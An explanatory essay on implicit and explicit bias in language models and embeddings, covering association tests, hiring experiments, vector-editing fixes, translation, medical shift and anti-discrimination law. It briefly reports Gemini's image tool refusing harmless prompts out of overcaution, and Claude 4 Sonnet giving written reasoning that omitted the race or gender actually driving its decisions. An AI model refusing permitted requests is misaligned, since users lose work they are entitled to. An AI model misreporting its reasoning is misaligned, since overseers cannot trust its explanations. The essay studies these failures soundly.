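GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did well on the standard tests of bias. One of them includes questions such as which of two unemployed people, one black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time.

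Such questions measure explicit bias, the stereotypes a model endorses when asked about them openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for implicit bias, which appears only in indirect tasks. WEAT needs access to a model's vectors, which companies often keep private, so the researchers turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt.

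The prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about family and half about careers. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about careers) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means it showed no lean, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In one run with 14 school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

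The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat in the spring of 2024. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 tests showed a statistically significant bias, all except those for Asian and Hispanic names. Race produced the strongest associations, followed by gender, health and religion. For sexual orientation, the bias was in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. With so many prompts, even a slight bias would be statistically significant, so some of the 19 may have been small.

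In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them different roles. For example, it described a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another version, it matched a black and a white candidate with the jobs of executive and secretary. The score was the share of decisions that put the marginalised group at a disadvantage, so 0.5 would be unbiased.

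The decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes (all except those about Buddhism and body weight), though less strongly than the associations. Models refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the association prompts. GPT-4 was fairer when it judged one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study a subject, it answered yes 91 per cent of the time for science and 100 per cent for the humanities.

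To test whether associations predicted decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes with two possible values. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when the association score was one point higher, which is the difference between no lean and fully stereotyped. If the chance of such a decision were 50 per cent with no lean, it would be about 73 per cent with fully stereotyped associations.

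This result is less convincing because GPT-4 gave both the associations and the decision in response to a single prompt. Its list of associations was part of the text it was continuing when it made the decision, so it may have just kept to the pattern it had started. The decisions also closely matched the associations in content, a limitation Bai and colleagues acknowledge. However, they found that the prompt-based score predicted decisions better than a WEAT-like score computed from OpenAI's separate embedding models. The two scores had a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts.

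### Do such prompts invite stereotyped answers?

A model that has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" can base its choice on almost nothing except the gender of the names. The prompt doesn't offer "neither". If the model gives Julia even a slightly higher probability than Ben for each family word, and always writes the likelier name, it will score 1. Havinga's experiment with phrases by girls and boys showed the same effect.

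In May 2024, when the study was still a preprint, Jessica Hullman argued in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* that the study's results shouldn't surprise anyone. Alignment training changes how a model responds to prompts like those used in the training, but doesn't guarantee a change in its responses to other prompts. With so many possible prompts, researchers can always construct some that reveal a bias. Like Caliskan and colleagues in 2016, Hullman doubted that developers could remove the unwanted associations without damaging useful ones.

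Hullman suggested judging a demonstration of bias partly by how likely its prompts are to occur in real use. By that standard, the word lists matter less than the job assignments, and both matter less than a test with actual résumés. The main finding, that the associations survived alignment training, still holds because the models so often followed the stereotype when they could have mixed the two names evenly.

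### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Alignment training may strengthen some of these associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, before and after alignment training. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. For example, they used an explicit prompt to ask how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", and an implicit one to ask it to match the four words.

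Alignment training lowered the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On implicit prompts, where random answers would give 50 per cent, it raised the share from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They ran an implicit prompt, copied the model's internal vector for "black" or "white", and inserted it into a second prompt in place of a blank. The second prompt asked whether the blank referred to race or colour. They then calculated

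race-blind score = change in the probability of "color" − change in the probability of "race"

averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the vector mostly represents a colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the implicit prompts, almost the same as on prompts that were openly about colours (0.189). With names such as DeShawn and Jake, it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the context was clear. The version without alignment training scored −0.022, which means that it kept both meanings open.

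They propose that alignment training teaches a model to suppress negative statements when it represents a word as racial. If the model represents "black" as a colour, it doesn't suppress them, and it pairs the word with "guilty" or "revolver".

This suggested the unusual remedy of adding information about race instead of removing it. Sun and colleagues copied the vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. Biased answers from the 8B model fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Inserting the vectors in early layers worked best. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question received an answer about race. When they changed only the first 20 of its 32 layers, biased answers fell to 42.3 per cent, slightly below the even split. Explicit bias fell too, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. Changing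 all the layers reduced explicit bias further, to 0.5 per cent, but the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent.

The experiment supports the 2016 preprint's argument for awareness, because a model can apply a rule about race only if it recognises that race is involved. But it also gives reason to doubt that the 91.4 per cent measures racism. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, then pairing it with "horrible" may reflect the way people write about darkness. When the implicit prompts used racial names, only 38.5 per cent of the aligned model's answers were biased against black people. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever people could plausibly take it as racial. That is a defensible standard for what a model should print, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a black person.

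Ambiguous words can't explain every case of implicit bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) gave the word association test to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, with "transgender" and "cisgender" as the two labels. Neither word has a second meaning, such as a colour. The models showed no bias when asked openly, yet they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" in both English and Spanish.

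Naming the group explicitly can also increase the bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models link Straattaal, a Dutch way of speaking used in ethnically mixed groups, with the names of people from migrant backgrounds. The scores were 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.80 for GPT-5.1, both released in 2025. When the prompt named the ethnic categories, the larger models' scores rose close to 1. Part of this link may reflect knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, which developers have less reason to train away than a link between race and guilt.

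### Prejudice against a dialect

Some older models already avoided insulting a group by name while judging its members harshly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). Without mentioning race, they gave the models sentences in African American English or standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. In one setting, the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning.

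When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it favoured most included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "rude". Psychologists surveyed Americans' stereotypes of black people several times between 1933 and 2012. The models' judgements of the dialect most closely matched the 1933 survey and were more negative than the stereotypes recorded in any of the surveys.

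The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. A general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar didn't adequately explain the results. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about black people more positive without improving their judgements of the dialect, so the gap between the two grew. These models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

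### Does reasoning lower implicit bias?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them detect stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compared models with and without such reasoning on the word association test. It used the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in Bai and colleagues' study and ran each test 50 times.

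| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the clearest because the same model ran with reasoning on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so differences in training may also have contributed to the gap. Llama had no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

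Across all the models, the stereotype linking race with guilt weakened most, and the one about skin tone hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, which fits Sun and colleagues' account of ambiguity.

To find out whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. People write about causing damage and restoring peace, so "cause" acquires a negative association and "restore" a positive one. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations. The most likely explanation is that the GPT and Claude models kept what they had learned from text, and that reasoning helped them apply norms about social groups from their alignment training. Developers had no reason to include norms about words like "cause" in that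 training.

Reasoning helped less in a medical setting, where Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that it didn't significantly reduce implicit bias. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, they tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The average bias score for race was 0.61. As in Bai and colleagues' study, stronger associations correlated with more discriminatory decisions.

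### Written instructions in hiring and lending

Decisions about job applicants are a more practical test. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company whose screening software many large employers use, must face claims that its programs discriminated against black, female and older applicants, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Early results with written instructions were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, studied Claude 2.0, made by their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about matters such as job offers, loans and visas, where "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Varying the person's age, race and gender produced 9,450 prompts.

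The discrimination score compares each group with white 60-year-old men, using the logarithm of the odds:

score = log[p / (1 − p)] for the group − log[p / (1 − p)] for white 60-year-old men

Here p is the probability of "yes". If p is 50 per cent for the comparison group, a score of 1 means p is 73 per cent for the group being tested. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effect was much smaller when the prompt gave only a name.

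Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of these differences. One of the best instructions told the model that discrimination is illegal. Another told it that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if it had never seen them. Both brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 54 per cent. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model hadn't removed the differences by giving everyone the same answer. Asking it not to discriminate, however emphatically, was less effective than either instruction.

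### When the task becomes realistic

The descriptions in that study were a paragraph long. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions would still work in conditions closer to real recruitment. They used real résumés, changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate, and had models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

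In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the name and location of a company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in the interview rates of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached about 12 points and consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap was the reverse of the one Bertrand and Mullainathan had found among human employers.

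Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The gaps caused by Meta's description disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity determined the direction of the bias, but deleting those remarks left the bias about the same.

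The averages they report all come from prompts with an instruction, so we can't tell from them how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the bias, increased it, or had no effect. Tamkin and colleagues had suggested that Claude 2.0's preferences might come from the model overgeneralizing training meant to counteract racism and sexism. If so, the rules may have partly caused the bias in hiring.

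The models' explanations didn't help to detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the indicated race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* also found that bias in five models' reasoning was only loosely related to bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. An employer therefore can't rely on a model's explanations to establish that it followed an instruction.

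### Editing the model's internal vectors

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a form of erasure applied while the model runs. They used the short descriptions from Tamkin and colleagues' study to find directions for race and gender in each layer of a model:

1. Run the model on descriptions of people from two groups, such as black and white, and average its internal vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
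3. Calculate b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every vector to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The last step is the same as neutralising word vectors, except that it sets the component to the midpoint instead of zero. Setting it to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black. Without the edit, the models favoured those candidates over ones linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also signal prestige or other qualities, but the edit worked by using a direction learned from descriptions of race, which suggests that the models were using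 the college as a proxy for race.

The edit slightly lowered most of the models' scores on a general test of knowledge. Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 2's by about 0.5, but the smaller Gemma 3's fell by 3.7. The edit requires access to a model's internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could try it only on four models with public weights. Employers who rent a model through a company's website usually can't make such changes themselves.

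This remedy removes information about race, while Sun and colleagues' remedy adds it. Both reduced the bias they targeted, but in different tasks. In the word test, the model had learned a norm in alignment training but failed to apply it, and adding information about race led the model to do so. In hiring, the model could already infer race from the candidate's name or college, and it could judge the candidate's qualifications without knowing race.

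### Later tests of hiring decisions

Gao and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively black or white. The models received no instruction against bias and gave no reasoning.

| Model | Released | Racial gap in callbacks (percentage points) |
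|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of black names |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of black names |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | no significant gap |

None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, most later models favoured women, and GPT-5.4 mini again showed no significant gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models also consistently favoured women across 70 professions.

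Gao and colleagues think that alignment training first reversed the old bias and then, as it improved, moved models towards neutrality. The reversal fits the other studies, but Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about that generation. The result for GPT-5.4 mini also needs a harder test. The prompts named the employer, job and location but didn't describe the company's culture or limit the number of interviews, the details that brought back bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. A model that decides fairly may also still distinguish between groups internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions in a model's internal vectors.

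The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama and Mistral, to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills. On average, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. An employer who checked only interview rates could therefore conclude that a model favoured women and miss a salary gap in favour of men.

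Much of the salary gap came from the adjectives used to describe candidates. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", as real descriptions often do. When Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

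## Which features of the setting decide whether a correction works?

A correction that works in one setting can fail when the task, the language, the people affected or the law changes. Google's rule for translating pronouns removed nearly all the bias it targeted, but its attempt to make generated pictures more diverse produced images of Black Nazi soldiers. A threshold adjustment that almost closed the gap between age groups in some hospital wards widened it in others. Some corrections that work well would probably be illegal for an American employer to use.

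### A translator and an image generator

In 2018 Google Translate began offering both "he" and "she" for the Turkish "o", instead of picking one. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* describes the first version, which covered Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English, and single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

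For Turkish, the program detected whether a query was gender-neutral and then translated it twice, once for each gender. The two translations often differed in other ways too, so up to 40 per cent of eligible queries still got only one answer, according to the Google engineer Melvin Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The replacement has three steps:

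1. Translate the sentence as usual.
2. If the translation specifies a gender that the original left open, rewrite it with the other gender.
3. Show both versions, provided they differ only in gender.

Google counted a translation as biased if it chose a gender that the original did not specify. By this measure, the new system reduced bias by at least 90 per cent for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60 to 95 per cent. When the system offered two versions, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time. These are Google's own figures, and they cover isolated sentences. A system that translates one sentence at a time can't use the previous sentence to determine that the nurse is John's brother. Deery and Bailey found that the system got this case wrong.

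In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people, and tuned it to show a range of ethnicities. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and over its apparent refusal to depict white people. Google turned the feature off after about three weeks. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses had "shown bias".

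In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the image generator's failures. The tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Google gave no figures for how often either problem occurred.

The aim made sense for one of Raghavan's examples, a picture of someone walking a dog, because nothing in that request determines the person's ethnicity. Both of Google's rules should apply only when a request leaves the person's gender or ethnicity open. Translate can usually check this from the grammar, but an image generator also needs historical information, because race isn't explicit in a word like "Viking".

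Mistakes also do less harm in Translate. If it offers an unnecessary second translation, the reader can ignore it and use the first. The image generator changed the picture itself, so users got a false picture instead of the one they wanted. These users were in much the same position as Caliskan and colleagues' historian, who needs the stereotypes that debiasing removes.

### Languages in which every noun has a gender

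Standard debiasing assumes that a word like "nurse" should have no gender. This doesn't hold in Spanish, where "enfermero" means a male nurse and "enfermera" a female one, so their vectors should lean in opposite directions. Nouns for objects also have grammatical gender, which can differ between languages. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish but feminine in German, and the reverse is true of "moon".

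Embeddings pick up grammatical gender because articles and adjectives change with the noun. In Spanish, "la" and "pequeña" appear beside "luna" (moon) just as they do beside "niña" (girl). McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, ran WEAT on embeddings trained on film and television subtitles. Masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words, with an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2. The stereotype about careers and families had an effect size of 1.6 in English but only 0.85 in German, where it wasn't statistically significant.

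Reducing every word in the text to its dictionary form, which removes the gendered endings, nearly eliminated the grammatical association. Each language had fewer than 3 million words of text, so the figures for stereotypes are rough, but the grammatical effect is too large to be an accident.

A gender direction estimated from pairs like "hombre" and "mujer" (man and woman) therefore mixes grammar with social meaning. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separated the two. They found a second direction, k, that best distinguishes about 3,000 masculine nouns from 3,000 feminine ones. It had a cosine similarity of 0.39 with the direction d from the word pairs. They then removed the overlap:

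social gender direction = d − (d · k)k

They also needed a new definition of bias, since "enfermero", the masculine form of "nurse", should lean male. They called a pair of job titles biased if one form leaned further toward its own gender than the other. In Spanish, the female forms leaned further. Moving both forms along the social direction until they were equally far from neutral cut the overall imbalance from 3.69 to 0.31.

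A company with a tested English method might prefer to debias the English vectors and then align the Spanish vectors with them. This approach left the imbalance at 3.57. Alignment mostly rotates all the Spanish vectors together, so the distances between them hardly change.

The fall to 0.31 is limited evidence that the correction works, because the method equalises almost exactly what the score measures. A translation test gives more independent evidence. Given an English job title and a feminine Spanish adjective, the program had to find the feminine Spanish title, such as "doctora". On a scale where 1 means the right word always ranks first, the program scored 0.69 for masculine titles and 0.21 for feminine ones. Combining the two methods narrowed this gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Debiasing English first did help in this test, narrowing the gap to 0.39 on its own.

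Language models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word have the same problem. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) estimated the grammatical direction by subtracting the average vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns. Removing this direction shrank the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects by 93 per cent and kept 82 per cent of the distinction between job titles such as "actor" and "actriz". They studied only Spanish and French, and did not test whether stereotypes or decisions improved.

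### When the population changes

Engineers fit a correction to data about particular people, and it may not work for others. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They developed it on records from a Boston hospital's general units, then tested it on patients in the hospital's cardiac units.

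The model's accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups in both the general and the cardiac units. Adjusting its output to equalise error rates by age cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

One reason is that the original model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units. An adjustment that helps this group in the general units can add to its advantage in the cardiac units.

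Equalised odds is guaranteed to carry over from one place to another if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both places among people of the same group with the same true outcome. A hospital that differs only in having more old patients meets this condition. The cardiac units didn't, because even patients of the same age and sex had different illnesses and treatments.

A model can also become unfair in this way even if no one has tried to correct it. Schrouff and colleagues tested a program that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed by 1.05 points between age groups in the United States, but by 12.86 points in Colombia.

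In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, many with fairness corrections, and tested them on X-rays from other places. Several corrections worked well in Boston. But in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another 3, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

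In medical imaging, the models that stayed fairest in new places were often those whose internal vectors revealed least about patients' age, sex or race. This favours vector debiasing, though the finding may not apply to text. A threshold for each group depends on how that group's scores are distributed, which varies from place to place, whereas a model that ignores age has one fewer local pattern to rely on. An organisation that prefers thresholds can set new ones for each place if it has local records of people's groups and outcomes.

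### Fair by sex, fair by race

A program can treat men and women alike, and black and white people alike, while rejecting every black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a program that selects only black men and white women. With 100 applicants of each kind, the results are:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
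| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit of the totals alone would show perfect demographic parity. Nobody is likely to build this program on purpose, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

Checking every combination of traits is hard. Four traits with two values each produce 80 groups, including those defined by only some of the traits, and many of these groups will be too small for reliable figures. Auditors also have to limit which groups they consider because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong.

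Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested a program that detects hate speech on tweets from 80 groups of people, defined by combinations of gender, age, race and location. The largest gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate was 0.338. Iterative nullspace projection, applied to each trait separately, reduced the average gap from 0.102 to 0.079 but the largest gap only to 0.333. Applying it to all 80 groups raised the largest gap to 0.453, unless the researchers accepted a greater loss of accuracy.

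Training the program with a limit on the gap for every group worked much better, reducing the largest gap to 0.135. But when the researchers trained a program to tell nurses from surgeons, limits on the separate traits (0.134) worked slightly better than limits on every combination of traits (0.170). Auditors should therefore measure the combinations even if the correction doesn't use them.

Correcting one trait can also disturb another. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, that had been debiased for gender. Words that the original model linked with men became less associated with South East Asians of both sexes and much more associated with white people. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) found a similar problem in word vectors. Adding or averaging the bias directions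 for gender and race, then removing the result, left more bias against groups defined by both traits than doing nothing.

### When the law forbids the correction

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law against job discrimination, makes group thresholds risky for employers. It forbids them to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, sex, religion, colour or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). An employer who lowered the threshold for women from 0.60 to 0.52 would appear to be doing that. Lawyers can still argue over whether a machine-learned screening program is such a test, which *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) treats as a separate issue.

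Other race-conscious corrections can also be unlawful. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a claim of disparate impact. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. An employer needed a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to be liable, which the city lacked.

*Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that some corrections need no such justification, because taking account of race isn't always discrimination. Suppose an employer uses data on applicants' race to discover that a feature puts black applicants at a disadvantage and doesn't predict job performance. If the employer then drops the feature for everyone, all applicants face the same rule.

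The US Justice Department took a stricter view in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) says that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, dropping the feature might also be unlawful, depending on the employer's motive. The opinion also calls the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. It would let employers defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

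The opinion may guide federal agencies, but Kim and Eisler point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a later administration can reverse it. It also doesn't amend Title VII or stop private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers can therefore still face lawsuits over programs they leave uncorrected.

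Kim and Eisler think such claims should be easier to prove against a program than against a manager, because an expert can run the program again with different inputs. In the case against Workday, a judge described its screening system as a "unified policy", which helped the applicants bring their claims jointly. The main obstacle is that rejected applicants rarely have the data.

An American employer can be sued for leaving a disparity alone or for correcting it by treating groups differently. The safest remedies, such as replacing a poor predictor with a better one, apply one rule to everyone and have a business reason apart from reducing the disparity.

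The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with the data that corrections require. It allows providers of high-risk systems, which include programs for screening job applicants, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 extends this permission, with similar safeguards, to providers and users of other AI systems.

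Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them. Permission to use data does not by itself allow a company to set a different threshold for each group. That depends on European equality law, which permits positive action only within limits.

### How people respond to the recommendations

Employers often use a program's output as advice, so whether a correction works also depends on the person who reads that output. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues, including Caliskan, had 528 people choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even people who thought the advice was poor sometimes followed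 its bias.

A human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against a biased program. This makes correcting the program more valuable, but people don't always respond to a correction as intended. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues gave participants shortlists with balanced numbers of men and women. This corrected the gender bias in the participants' recommendations for some occupations, but made no difference for others, where they had a persistent preference for one gender.

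People may also apply the same advice unequally. In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants used a risk score to make predictions about criminal defendants. Their responses to it raised the predicted risk for black defendants and lowered it for white ones. All three studies were experiments, and professional recruiters and judges may behave differently. Still, an audit of the program alone would have missed both the unequal use of the scores and the preferences that remained after the shortlists were balanced.

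### Naming the harm

Selbst, boyd and colleagues made a similar criticism of fairness research in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They describe a "framing trap", in which engineers test a program for fairness but leave out the people and institutions that act on its output, and a "portability trap", in which engineers reuse a solution in a social setting it wasn't designed for. The portability trap can occur even within one building, as in Schrouff and colleagues' hospital.

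In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed how 146 papers on language technology use the word "bias". Many of the papers didn't explain why the behaviour they measured was harmful, and their methods often didn't match their stated concerns. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

Google Translate's measure comes close to this standard. It counts cases in which the program assigns a gender the writer didn't specify, so anyone can see what the correction is supposed to prevent. A lower WEAT score doesn't show this, and it may not change any decision.

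Developers of general-purpose systems can't foresee every use. The supplier of a word embedding doesn't know whether a customer will screen CVs or study old newspapers, but still has to choose whether the default vectors are corrected or uncorrected. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neutral default is reasonable for customers who never consider which version they need, provided the supplier also offers the original vectors.

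Selbst's and Blodgett's arguments allow for defaults of this kind, but they show why a supplier's general test can't replace a test by the organisation that uses the system. In hiring, the employer should test the system with its own prompts and job descriptions, because adding such details brought back bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.
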